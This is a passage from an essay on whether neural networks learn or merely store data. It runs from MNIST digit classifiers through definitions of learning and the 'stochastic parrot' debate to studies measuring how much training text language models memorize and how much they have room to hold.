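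The sender doesn't have to transmit the weights. Both sides start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first label, and both sides train on it identically. Both networks then give the same probabilities for the second image, and these determine the code for the second label. They repeat this for the remaining labels, though in practice they would work in batches. Statisticians call this prequential coding. The number of bits each label takes depends on how well the network predicted it *before* training on it, so the total length of the message measures how well the network predicted new cases over the course of training.

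If LeNet-5 made errors at its final rate of 0.95% from the start, and the code gave the network's answer a 99.05% chance of being right, encoding the labels would take about 6,500 bits. The true figure would be higher because the network predicts poorly at first, but it would have to be thirty times as high to cancel the saving. With random labels, the earlier labels give no information about the next one, so each label still takes 3.32 bits.

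Nearest neighbours does well on this version too. At an error rate of 5%, the same calculation gives about 26,700 bits. A lookup table that recognises only exact copies saves nothing, because none of the images it needs to label matches an earlier one exactly. So in the compression test, storing examples shortens the message only when they are combined with a good measure of similarity.

### The psychologists' definition

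Psychologists have to define learning for animals whose insides they mostly can't inspect. *Learning In Autonomous Robots* contrasts two views of learning in AI. For Simon, learning depends on an internal change of representation. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling measured it as an external change in behaviour, a view the paper connects with experience of experiments on physical robots.

In *What Is Learning?* (2013), Jan De Houwer, Dermot Barnes-Holmes and Agnes Moors also define learning by behaviour, as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment. They call the definition functional because it relates behaviour to the environment and takes no position on the mechanism in between. A dog that starts salivating at a bell has learned if the pairing of bell and food caused the change, whatever happened in its brain. A change caused by injury or growing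 older isn't learning.

Part of the definition applies directly to networks. A researcher can establish what caused a change in behaviour by training the same network on different labels, which is a cleaner experiment than most that are possible with dogs. But a network isn't an organism, so the definition has to be stretched to cover it. The definition also doesn't require behaviour to improve, or the change to carry over to anything new. De Houwer and colleagues use "regularity" broadly enough to include two events that occur together once. A single image shown with a label would therefore count as a regularity, even if someone had picked the label at random.

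### Is storage learning?

The table applies the definitions to four cases. One is a lookup table, which returns the stored label for an exact copy of a training image and a guess for any other image.

| Definition | Lookup table | Nearest neighbours | Network fitted to random labels | Ordinary digit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon or Mitchell, same images again | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Simon or Mitchell, new images | no | yes | no | yes |
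| Scott, retrievable experience | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Valiant, judged by a test set | no | yes, if ε is about 5% | no | yes, if ε is about 1% |
| Compression, sending everything stored | no | no | no | only if the network is small |
| Compression, labels in sequence | no | yes | no | yes |
| De Houwer and colleagues, extended to machines | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Ordinary digit networks pass every test, except that large ones fail the cruder compression test. The lookup table and the network fitted to random labels get the same result in every row, which seems right, since training on random labels is just a laborious way to build a lookup table. The definitions disagree about whether these two have learned anything, and everyday English is divided on the same point. An actor learns his lines, and a child who can recite the alphabet has learned it, although neither can be tested on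 a new case. The National University of Singapore slide lists memorizing as a kind of learning alongside generalizing from experience.

A language model that has memorized a poem has learned it, in one correct sense of the word. But this sense doesn't help in the argument with the critics, because a machine that only copies and stores text could do the same. When people say that a neural network learns to read digits, they mean that it can read images of digits that weren't in its training data.

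In *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Chaibub Neto (2018) defined learning as discovering patterns in the training images that are associated with the concept behind the label, and memorization as discovering patterns that are unrelated to it. Both happen during training. He treated generalization as separate from learning, because even a network that has learned well will fail on new images that don't share the relevant patterns.

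To tell learning from memorization, he trained networks to distinguish pullovers from coats in small greyscale pictures and took the last hidden layer's output for each picture. He then trained a simple classifier on these outputs, once with the true labels and many times with shuffled ones, and tested it on slightly scrambled copies of the training pictures. If the classifier beats chance with shuffled labels, the outputs must still contain details of individual pictures, which he counts as memorization. If it does even better with the true labels, the network has learned. By this standard, all the networks he tried on the real pictures had learned, and they also did well on pictures kept out of training.

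Chaibub Neto then replaced the pictures with pure noise and reported the surprising result that networks could still learn. This looks like a fault in the test. Noise contains no information about pullovers, so nothing the network extracted could help it label a new noise image. Because he scored the networks on altered copies of the training data, a network could get credit for learning when it had only memorized which label went with which noise image, a possibility that only a test on new examples can rule out.

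### Objections to the word

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that AI researchers gave their programs "wishful mnemonics", names that assumed what the researchers still had to prove. In his best-known example, which Bender and Inie (2026) quote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, a researcher calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott argued that this begs the question and may mislead the researcher most of all. He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

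Bender and Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, extend the complaint to most current talk about AI. They object to verbs like "think", "recognize" and "understand", to saying software "ignores" something (which implies it could have paid attention), and to saying a person "asked" a chatbot a question. They think such words oversell the product, encourage misplaced trust and obscure who is responsible for what a system does. They prefer to describe what a model is "good for" rather than what it is "good at".

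"Learn" isn't among the words they list, but Bender is wary of it elsewhere. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'* (2024), she puts "learned" in quotation marks when she writes that what is missing from the training data can't be learned. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she also puts "training data" in quotation marks, and she criticises the founders of the field for assuming without argument that computers can learn.

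The same article still describes machine learning in terms that Mitchell could accept. Machine learning algorithms, Bender writes, "extract patterns from input datasets" and use them to produce outputs for inputs that were not in the data. She objects to the ambition to build a machine that learns as flexibly as people do, but not to measuring generalization on held-out examples. Because machines learn from data, that ambition assumes that data can represent all of human experience. She thinks this assumption has led to real harm, such as software that supposedly detects criminality in a photograph of a face.

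Bender disagrees less about the facts than the quotation marks around "learning" suggest. She accepts that training extracts patterns which work on new inputs, but doubts that "learning" is a safe name for this, given what else people associate with the word. That worry is reasonable for language models sold as companions or tutors, but it doesn't distinguish them from digit classifiers. Bender and Inie's list of words to avoid includes "recognize", so anyone who follows their advice strictly can't say that the MNIST network recognizes a 7.

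The psychologist Gary Lupyan is among the researchers who use the word "learn" literally. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), he writes that a general-purpose network can learn language with a simple rule for lowering its prediction error, the capacity to connect distant words, and a large body of text. He dismisses the objection that a model can't draw a sentence's grammatical tree by pointing out that his five-year-old can't either but is a highly competent speaker.

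He is less convincing when he calls the phrase "stochastic parrots" an insult to the intelligence of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, who could surely tell competent language from parroting. People are not reliable judges of this. Bender recounts that Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA could keep up a conversation by swapping pronouns and adding stock phrases, so that "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" The number of satisfied users is therefore poor evidence that a system has learned anything, much weaker than its performance on cases that its designers chose to expose mere copying.

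McDermott's advice about the word "understand" also applies to "learn". One can give training a neutral name, such as G0034, and then check whether it meets a definition of learning that people would also apply outside computing. He wrote that a researcher who uses such a word in advance begs the question "until proven innocent", so evidence could still justify the word. Showing that a model understands would require more evidence than showing that it learns.

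### A working criterion

In this comparison of digit networks and language models, a network has learned something if training improves its performance on new cases more than storing the training examples would.

An ability counts as learned only if training caused it, which excludes anything the designers built in. Researchers can check this by comparing the trained network with the same network before training, or after training on shuffled labels. The network must also succeed on new cases. These come from the same source as the training examples unless someone specifies a different one, since every method fails if the test differs enough from the training. Passing shows that the network has picked up some regularity, but further tests are needed to identify which one. For example, a network that beats chance on a collection of photographs labelled "criminal" and "not criminal" may have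 learned something about how the photographs were taken.

The condition about storage is stricter than Mitchell's definition. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels is the baseline to beat here, so it can't pass, even though it improves on new digits and many people would say it learns. The condition is strict because, if critics hold that language models get by on stored text, a standard that stored text can meet can't settle the argument.

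LeNet-5 passes easily, with 1% errors against 5% for nearest neighbours. The linear classifier is a harder case because it makes more errors than nearest neighbours, 12% against 5%. But nearest neighbours keeps all 60,000 images, while the classifier's weights take up 62,800 bits. A fair comparison gives both methods the same amount of space. Even at one bit per pixel, 62,800 bits can store only about 80 images with their labels, or eight examples of each digit. Nearest neighbours would then have eight 7s, a very small sample of how people write a 7, while the classifier's weights draw on about 6,000.

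## The argument from the digit classifier to the language model

LeNet-5 meets the working criterion for learning, and that is enough for a short argument about language models.

1. A digit network is only a statistical predictor. It outputs ten probabilities, and training adjusts its weights to lower the loss.
2. A digit network learns, in the ordinary sense of the word.
3. Therefore, being only a statistical predictor does not prevent a network from learning.
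4. Therefore, someone who calls a language model a stochastic parrot, meaning that it is only a statistical predictor, has not shown that it learned nothing.

The argument works by counterexample. Anyone who reasons "it only predicts, so it can't have learned anything" relies on the rule that predictors don't learn, and one predictor that does learn refutes that rule. A critic could avoid this refutation by denying premise 2, but the complaint would then apply to all of machine learning, not just language models.

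Premise 1 is true if "only" describes how the digit network was trained and what it outputs. If the word instead means that the network contains nothing except a list of frequencies, the premise is false, because the early layers of a convolutional network respond to patterns such as edges and corners. "Only" has to mean the same thing in step 4.

The digit classifier shows only that being a statistical predictor doesn't prevent a network from learning something meaningful. In the same way, bats show that being a mammal doesn't prevent an animal from flying, but they give us no reason to think that dogs fly. A network fitted to random labels is also a statistical predictor, and it does no better than guessing on new images. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) examine the slogans that language models can only predict the next token and that they are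 stochastic parrots. They find that neither implies a fundamental limit on what a model can do, but add that this "does not imply anything positive" about current models.

*Memetic Judo #3*, a 2023 forum post, also accepts that language models are probabilistic pattern replicators, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that they can't be intelligent. It argues that a stochastic parrot could in principle be generally intelligent, because the brain is a physical system, mathematical functions can simulate physical systems, and a large enough neural network can approximate any function. Even if every step holds, the approximation theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent on text will find them. For instance, the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels could have held weights that classify new photographs well, but training didn't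 find them.

### Three readings of the label

Step 4 uses a stipulated definition of "stochastic parrot." People use the phrase for at least three different claims, and the argument affects each one differently.

Some people who call a model a stochastic parrot mean that developers trained it to predict the next token and that the software draws its output at random from the predicted probabilities. This is true of a base model by construction, and the argument applies to it in full. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts the description for base models but objects when people treat it as a complete account of a product that has also had post-training and can use search tools and other software. One of Lin's examples is a policy of the Association for Psychological Science, which warns that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but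 not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks this wording sets the two kinds of plausibility against each other. That criticism seems harsh, because the sentence only describes what models *can* do and is true as written.

Others use "stochastic parrot" to mean that the model uses only surface co-occurrence, or which words tend to appear near which. This is an empirical claim that could be true of one model and false of another. The digit network can't settle it, because even on digits, what a network learns from prediction depends on its training data. A classifier trained on Coloured MNIST relies on the tint, while the same network trained without colour relies on shape.

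The claim also needs a limit on what counts as surface. If "co-occurrence" covers every pattern in text, however abstract, the claim is true of anything that learns from text, and no experiment could count against it. *Memetic Judo #3* gives the example that characters in stories usually do nothing after they die. The death and the later scene may be chapters apart, and a writer can word either in many ways, so counts of neighbouring words won't capture the pattern. A model that gives a low probability to a dead man opening a door has learned a regularity about characters, though only about characters in stories.

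On the remaining reading, which is closest to the 2021 definition, the model works without any reference to meaning. Whether this is true depends on the definition of meaning. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, or contact with the things that words refer to, a model trained only on text lacks it no matter how well it predicts. But such a model could still have learned something, just as the digit network learned to recognize digits without meaning anything by "7". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) says that a system that just predicts the next word might be a stochastic parrot if doing so entails being insensitive to meaning. Critics have to argue that it does entail this, and the digit network can't be used to refute them, since it doesn't mean anything either.

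### Seven versions of the parrot

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* divides the label more finely, into seven claims, and gives a verdict on each. The last column of the table, which isn't from the post, shows whether each claim is also true of a digit network.

| Version | Claim about language models | Verdict in the post | True of a digit network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They are chains of transition probabilities between tokens | dead | doesn't apply |
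| Optimization-artifact | Their abilities are brittle patterns left by gradient descent | ill or dead | partly |
| Unreasoning | Their internal process isn't reasoning | ill or dead | yes |
| Frozen | They can't revise beliefs after training | dead | yes |
| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | ill | yes |
| Social normative | Nobody can hold them to account for what they output | caged and unkillable | yes |
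| Spiritual | They lack consciousness or some other non-computational ingredient | unkillable | yes, presumably |

LeNet-5 learned to read digits even though it doesn't reason, its weights stay fixed after training, and it has no goals, social standing or (presumably) inner life. So a critic could be right that all five are true of a language model without having shown that it learned nothing. On the objection about fixed weights, the post points out that since GPT-3, language models have been able to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Some critics reply that this isn't real updating, but that dispute doesn't affect whether a model learns during training.

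The claim about brittleness is different because it concerns how well training carries over to new cases. The post considers this version weakened or close to refuted, citing research on internal models of the world and the expert-level mathematics of recent systems. The mathematics is weaker evidence here than it looks, because those systems have had extensive post-training.

The post also explains why the dispute has lasted so long. It borrows Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for a group of people who share a slogan but mean different things by it. A critic who loses the argument about one version can switch to another without admitting it. Defenders also benefit from this ambiguity, because by refuting the Markovian version they may appear to have refuted the claim about meaning too.

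### Is a language model a Markov chain?

The post's flat statement that language models "are not Markovian" is wrong. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A language model has a context window, which is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Let the current state be whatever is in the window. Once training is over, the model's next-token probabilities depend on nothing else. The software adds the new token at one end, drops the oldest at the other if the window is full, and this gives the next state. A language model with a fixed window is therefore a Markov chain by definition. (A product that also looks things up in outside files is a more complicated case.)

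The definition of a Markovian model restricts only what the probabilities depend on, not how the model calculates them. A Markovian model can therefore have meaningful internal states or learned representations, although the post says it can't. Similarly, a pocket calculator's answer depends only on the keys someone pressed, so a big enough table could replace it, but the calculator still does addition.

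A table is out of the question for a language model because of its size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token contexts is

$$50{,}000^5 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{23}$$

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that Google trained its PaLM 2 model on 3.6 trillion tokens. Even if no five-token sequence occurred twice in that text, it would contain only about one in 87 billion of the possible ones. Most of the others are gibberish that nobody will ever type, but real context windows are far longer than five tokens, and almost any full paragraph a person writes is new. The table would also be too large for the model to store, since a model with a trillion parameters would have about 300 billion possible five-token contexts for each parameter.

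The network therefore has to use the same parameters for a vast number of contexts, including ones that never occurred in training. In that sense it must generalize, but it may do so badly. An n-gram model can also handle an unfamiliar context, by ignoring everything except the last word or two. The size of the table shows that a language model must treat some contexts as alike, but we have to measure whether it groups them sensibly.

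### Hammers, strings and harmony

People on both sides of the Markov dispute tend to assume that if a language model is a Markov chain, it can't be anything more interesting. The philosophers Millière and Buckner call this reasoning the Redescription Fallacy. A critic commits it by arguing that a system lacks some cognitive capacity just because we can explain its operations in less abstract, more deflationary terms, such as statistical calculations or next-token predictions. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of neurons firing.

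LeNet-5 also has several true descriptions. It multiplies and adds numbers, it assigns probabilities to ten classes, and it responds to the ends and corners of pen strokes. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* points out that people who call a language model a next-token predictor have already chosen a fairly high-level description, since they could have called it a number cruncher. They prefer "predictor" because training rewarded the model for predicting tokens. The article argues that similar reasons justify going "a little further", though this can't establish how much further to go with a given model.

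A low-level description of a system does sometimes show that it can't do a task. Millière and Buckner accept the critic's argument when it comes with evidence that a system of that description is inherently incapable of the task. For example, a single unit that fires when a weighted sum of pixels exceeds a threshold can't be made to fire only when exactly one of two pixels has ink. Each pixel's weight would have to exceed the threshold, because either pixel alone should make the unit fire. The threshold couldn't be below zero, because a blank image shouldn't make it fire. But then the two weights together would also exceed the threshold, so the unit would fire when both pixels have ink. "It only computes a weighted sum" is therefore a sound objection to a single unit, but not to two layers of such units, which can do the task easily.

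Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, leave much less room for higher-level descriptions. They object to the common claim that nobody knows how neural networks work. People designed and built these systems, they argue, so we know the mechanism, what it is for, and the mathematical function it is supposed to approximate. They call this claim "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" and think it helps sell AI by making it mysterious. They add that people can't fully predict a pendulum or a database either, yet experts understand both.

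They are right that training involves no mystery, and that failing to predict a system is different from failing to understand it. But the history of MNIST is a reason to doubt that their list covers everything worth knowing. For about twenty years, engineers knew the design and purpose of their MNIST networks and the correct label of every image, but they apparently didn't know that the scores depended partly on the half-pixel shift that Yadav and Bottou discovered.

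The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the procedure it uses, and the parts that carry out the procedure. Guest and colleagues have a strong case about the task and the parts. The disagreement is about the procedure, which gradient descent determines by setting the weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." On this view, researchers typically don't know how their models perform a task and have to study them as natural scientists study nature. "Grown" is a slight exaggeration for LeNet-5, whose designers built in part of its structure.

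LeNet-1 is too small to hold even its training labels, so its weights must keep some differences between images and discard others. A defender of Guest and colleagues could reply that the unknown part is just the data stored in the weights, but we would still have to find out which differences the weights keep, which amounts to learning how LeNet-1 classifies digits.

### What Cao and Vempala prove

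*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a theorem relevant to another possible objection, that training a model to predict only the next token can't teach it anything about longer stretches of text.

If a model's next-token probabilities were exactly right, multiplying them together would give the right probability for a whole document. Real models are limited in size, and their probabilities have some error. Cao and Vempala ask whether errors that are hardly noticeable one token at a time could add up to text that is plainly wrong over *k* tokens.

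A distinguisher is a small program that receives a piece of text and the *k* tokens that follow it, and outputs 1 or 0. For example, it might output 1 whenever those *k* tokens contain an arithmetic mistake. If it outputs 1 for 12% of the model's continuations and 2% of the real ones, its advantage, α, is the difference, 0.10. The model's text is indistinguishable from real text, up to a tolerance ε, if no program below a certain size has an advantage greater than ε.

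The main idea of the proof is that any successful distinguisher can be turned into a better model. Take the probability that the model gives to each *k*-token continuation, multiply it by $e^{-\alpha}$ if the distinguisher outputs 1, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With α = 0.10, the faulty continuations lose about a tenth of their probability relative to the others. Cao and Vempala show that applying this to successive blocks of text lowers the average loss per token:

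$$L_{\text{new}} \le L_{\text{old}} - \frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

For *k* = 10, the reduction is at least 0.00025. The proof also shows that a slightly larger network can carry out the improved calculation. It uses recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory.

Developers don't have to find the distinguisher. Suppose they train one network to the lowest loss possible for its size, then do the same with a slightly larger one, and the loss falls by less than ε²/4*k*. Then no distinguisher of the given size can have an advantage above ε over the smaller network, because the larger network could have used it to lower the loss by more than ε²/4*k*. The loss can't fall by this much at every increase in size, since it starts at a finite value and can't go below zero. If the developers choose the starting size at random from a wide enough range, two networks are enough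 at least 90% of the time. The network size required grows only polynomially with *k* and doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It is about recurrent networks, but most current language models are transformers, which have a different design. Cao and Vempala also assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. The loss in their proof is an average over all the text the source could produce, whereas developers have a finite training set. The proof therefore doesn't show how much text a model needs before it does more than fit its training examples.

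The calculation time may also grow exponentially with *k*. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text, such as "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". A small program can check an answer by multiplying the factors and testing that they are prime, but nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers. A writer can easily produce such a document by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a next-token predictor can't do this because the product comes first in the text. If factoring is as hard as most experts believe, this is a sound argument from "it only predicts the next token" to a limit on what a model can do.

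*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes another such limit and attributes it to next-token prediction rather than to the transformer design. The problem arises with the usual training method, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every step. If those tokens include the beginning of a route, for instance, the model may be able to fill in the rest without learning to plan a route.

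The theorem also concerns whether the model's text matches the training text, not whether it is correct. Cao and Vempala mention factuality as something that a distinguisher could check, but they guarantee only that the model's text will pass about as often as the training text does. If 3% of the calculations in the training text are wrong, a model that never made a mistake would fail to match it, and a program that flags errors could tell the model's text from the training text. This doesn't matter for step 4, since a digit network trained on wrong labels would learn those too.

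### How alike the two cases are

The argument requires only that digit networks and language models both be statistical predictors. The further claim that language models learn "in the same way" requires the two to be more alike than that.

People labelled the MNIST digits, whereas a language model's right answers come from the raw text itself. But the digit network receives a person's judgement of what a picture shows only as a position in a list of ten outputs. If somebody swapped the labels of all the 7s and 3s, training would work just as well. Labels may matter for grounding, but they don't make the digit network's learning different in kind from the language model's.

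Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that a model can learn so much from raw text because the text contains so many variations. If "France" in "The capital of France is" becomes "Italy", the next word changes, but adding "As everyone knows" at the front makes no difference. Given enough variation, training can separate the words that matter from those that don't, much as an experimenter does by changing one condition at a time. The comparison overstates the similarity, since a model in training can't choose what to vary. Pietsch adds that the structure a model finds in text corresponds to the world only if the texts are adequately chosen.

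A language model produces sentences, and people are used to sentences coming from someone who understands them, so they are more likely to overrate it than a digit network that outputs ten probabilities. Lin warns against treating fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. The philosopher Ned Block made a related point in 1981 with an imaginary machine, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers had written down a good answer to every question a judge might ask. It would talk like an intelligent adult but would only be looking up its answers. Millière and Buckner suggest taking Blockhead as the default explanation of a language model's performance and asking whether the evidence refutes it. They think it does, although they accept that models can also reproduce long passages of their training text. The temptation to overrate fluent text doesn't undermine the four steps, but it does make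 people likely to go from "it has learned something" to "it understands".

A more serious difference is that the digit network has one well-defined task. If it classifies 99% of new digits correctly, we know nearly everything we want to know about whether it can read digits. Predicting the next token of any text involves spelling, grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else, and a model can have a good average loss while failing completely at one of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that gives these answers a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9 has an average loss only 0.00045 higher. Gomes and Shyam note that developers can predict fairly well how the loss will fall as models grow, but can't easily infer from the loss how a model will do on tests of abilities such as reasoning.

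The training task also differs more from the ability we care about than it does for a digit classifier. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites a 2022 finding that language models are better than people at predicting the next token of web text, possibly because they store more general knowledge. People understand the text but predict it less accurately, so a high score on this task can't be a direct measure of understanding. A claim that a language model has learned therefore needs to specify what it has learned, since evidence that it has learned grammar doesn't show that it has learned arithmetic.

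The biggest problem for the argument is the test data. MNIST's test images are separate from its training images, but language models train on a large share of the web, which may include the questions researchers use to test them. Millière and Buckner compare this to a student who finds the answer key online. They consider it nearly impossible to rule out that the training text of a model like GPT-4 contained a particular sentence pattern.

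Researchers can get round this with artificial languages. In one called SCAN, a network must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and the test commands combine familiar words in ways the training set leaves out. Early networks did badly. Later transformers scored well or even perfectly, many of them with an adjusted design or extra training examples. A test like this is as clean as MNIST, but it only shows what a network can learn from a small invented language. A chatbot trained on the web may have learned something else.

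Contaminated tests don't affect the logic of the argument, but they weaken the evidence needed for any stronger conclusion. The working criterion is success on new cases, and when a model has been trained on trillions of tokens, an outsider often can't tell which cases are new.

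## How much of a language model is stored text

Language models store some of their training text. An exhibit in the New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft compared a passage from GPT-4 with the newspaper's article about taxi licences. Given an earlier part of the article, GPT-4 continued it for hundreds of words with only scattered changes, such as "key initiatives" where the article has "priorities". General skill at predicting English can't explain a match that long.

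Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, reproduce the two passages and define memorization for lawyers. A model has memorized a text if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that text from the model. They argue that the copying happens during training, so the copy is in the weights whether or not anyone asks for it. They also stress that "not all learning is memorization". If critics are right that language models rely on stored text, such copies should make up most of what training puts into a model.

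### Passages that models reproduce word for word

The amount of copying varies greatly between texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely 14 models were to reproduce exact 50-token passages from 200 books in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several of the models were trained on. This is a demanding test because the token probabilities multiply. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.9 would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time.

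| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% likely | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% likely | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% of the book | 43.3% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, holds nearly all of the first Harry Potter book and George Orwell's *1984*, but almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author was suing Meta. Its success rate at reproducing passages drawn at random from Books3 was about 0.6%. The rate was below 2% for most of the 200 books, though it was above 10% for a good many.

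To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the models' training. In one 2025 novel, every passage had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, except the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, whose training text did not include whole copyrighted books, on a collection of essays from Books3. It reproduced only passages that the essays quote from elsewhere, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Those passages appear in many places on the web, so repetition probably explains much of why models memorize some texts and not others.

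Developers who test their own models report similar results. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, checked 965 training documents and found that the model's continuations mostly differed from the originals. The exceptions included medical instructions that appeared several times in the training text and standard web page headers. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of Portuguese web text, found that the model's output matched six or fewer consecutive words in over 99% of sampled documents. The Portuguese test checked only the model's most likely continuation, so it would miss a passage that the model produces one time in ten.

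An exact match can also make storage look more common than it is, because some text is easy to predict. A model can supply the word after "The United States of" without having stored the document. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests verbatim recall on unseen text as well. It compares 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training period of OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training text, with 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training ended.

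With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying was just good prediction. With 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to overlap with the training text. A more sensitive measure, which uses probabilities instead of only the most likely continuation, detected signs of memorization in about 2.6% of the 50-token training passages. The true share may be higher, because other passages may have left traces in the weights that this test missed.

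The same researchers compared each of four books in the training text of Llama 3.1 70B with a later book by the same author. They removed the later book's quotations from older works, then counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in the later book. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*.

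These shares include text that no one could realistically get the model to print. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, and at a thousand attempts a second, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would typically take longer than the age of the universe to appear. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. But a probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens averages about 0.38 per token, so the model predicts a passage just above that threshold unusually well even though it can't recite it. Counting only recited passages would therefore understate how much the weights retain of particular books.

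Computer code shows the same mixture of copying and predictability. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared a reference model with models that had trained on a set of Python functions. The reference model also produced some of the functions nearly word for word. It may have trained on near-identical code from another source, or the functions may be boilerplate that any competent model could fill in. A smaller model trained on the same data memorized up to 50% less.

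### How much a model has room for

The samples above cover a sliver of any model's training text. A limit on the total comes from asking how much a model could store at most. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small models on random strings, much as Zhang and colleagues had trained image classifiers on random labels. Each string consisted of 64 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. One such token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a whole string carries 704. Because no token gives any information about the next, the model has nothing to generalize from, and any improvement on guessing must come from storage:

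$$\text{bits stored} = 704\,N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(\text{string}_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of strings, and the sum is the length of the message needed to send them all using the trained model's probabilities. As the researchers added strings, the stored total rose and then levelled off, and this plateau is the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the plateau was about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 35,700 strings, or 3.65 bits per parameter. The average across all the designs they tried was 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter used 16 bits of memory and 3.83 when it used 32, and they give 3.6 as their summary figure.

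Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 2.9 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} \approx 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}$$

Llama 3 8B can store about 0.002 bits per training token. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) trained a standard GPT-2 model as a comparison, and it needed 4.35 bits per token to encode web text it had not seen. At that rate, Llama 3 8B could hold about 6.6 billion tokens if it stored nothing else, or one in every 2,300 of its training tokens.

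The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with 8 billion is a long extrapolation. The estimate also depends on the set-up. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) used a similar method on small transformers trained with random labels and got only about 0.785 bits per parameter. All such measurements are lower limits, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings. The uncertainty hardly matters for this argument, because even if all 16 bits of each parameter held training text, Llama 3 8B would store less than 0.01 bits per training token.

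The same arithmetic explains how a model can contain an entire novel. At GPT-2's rate, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs about 435,000 bits, so a model with room for 6.6 billion tokens could hold about 66,000 such novels. The model is too small to contain all of its training text, but it could easily contain any particular book.

A language model doesn't have room to store most of its training text word for word. That doesn't show that it learned anything useful from the text it didn't store, since a model could store a few thousand books and do badly on everything else. Having room to store examples also doesn't mean that a model will rely on storage. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in a kind of clock arithmetic, and some models with ample capacity to store the training problems still learned to solve new problems as soon as they learned the training ones.

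Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text, where they had to separate storage from generalization. In their example, a training document contains 2¹⁰⁰ written out in full, and a model that prints all 31 digits may have stored them or may be able to multiply. They therefore compared each model with a reference model, usually one trained on far more text, and counted as memorization only the bits by which the model could compress a passage further than the reference model could.

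With a small training set, the models could complete every training passage. As the training set grew, they completed fewer, until the rate for training passages was almost exactly the rate for unseen ones. Using the loss to tell whether an average passage had been in the training set would then work no better than chance. The researchers fitted a formula to these results. It predicts chance-level detection for any model trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875. They tested the formula on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using three training sets for which it predicted detection scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

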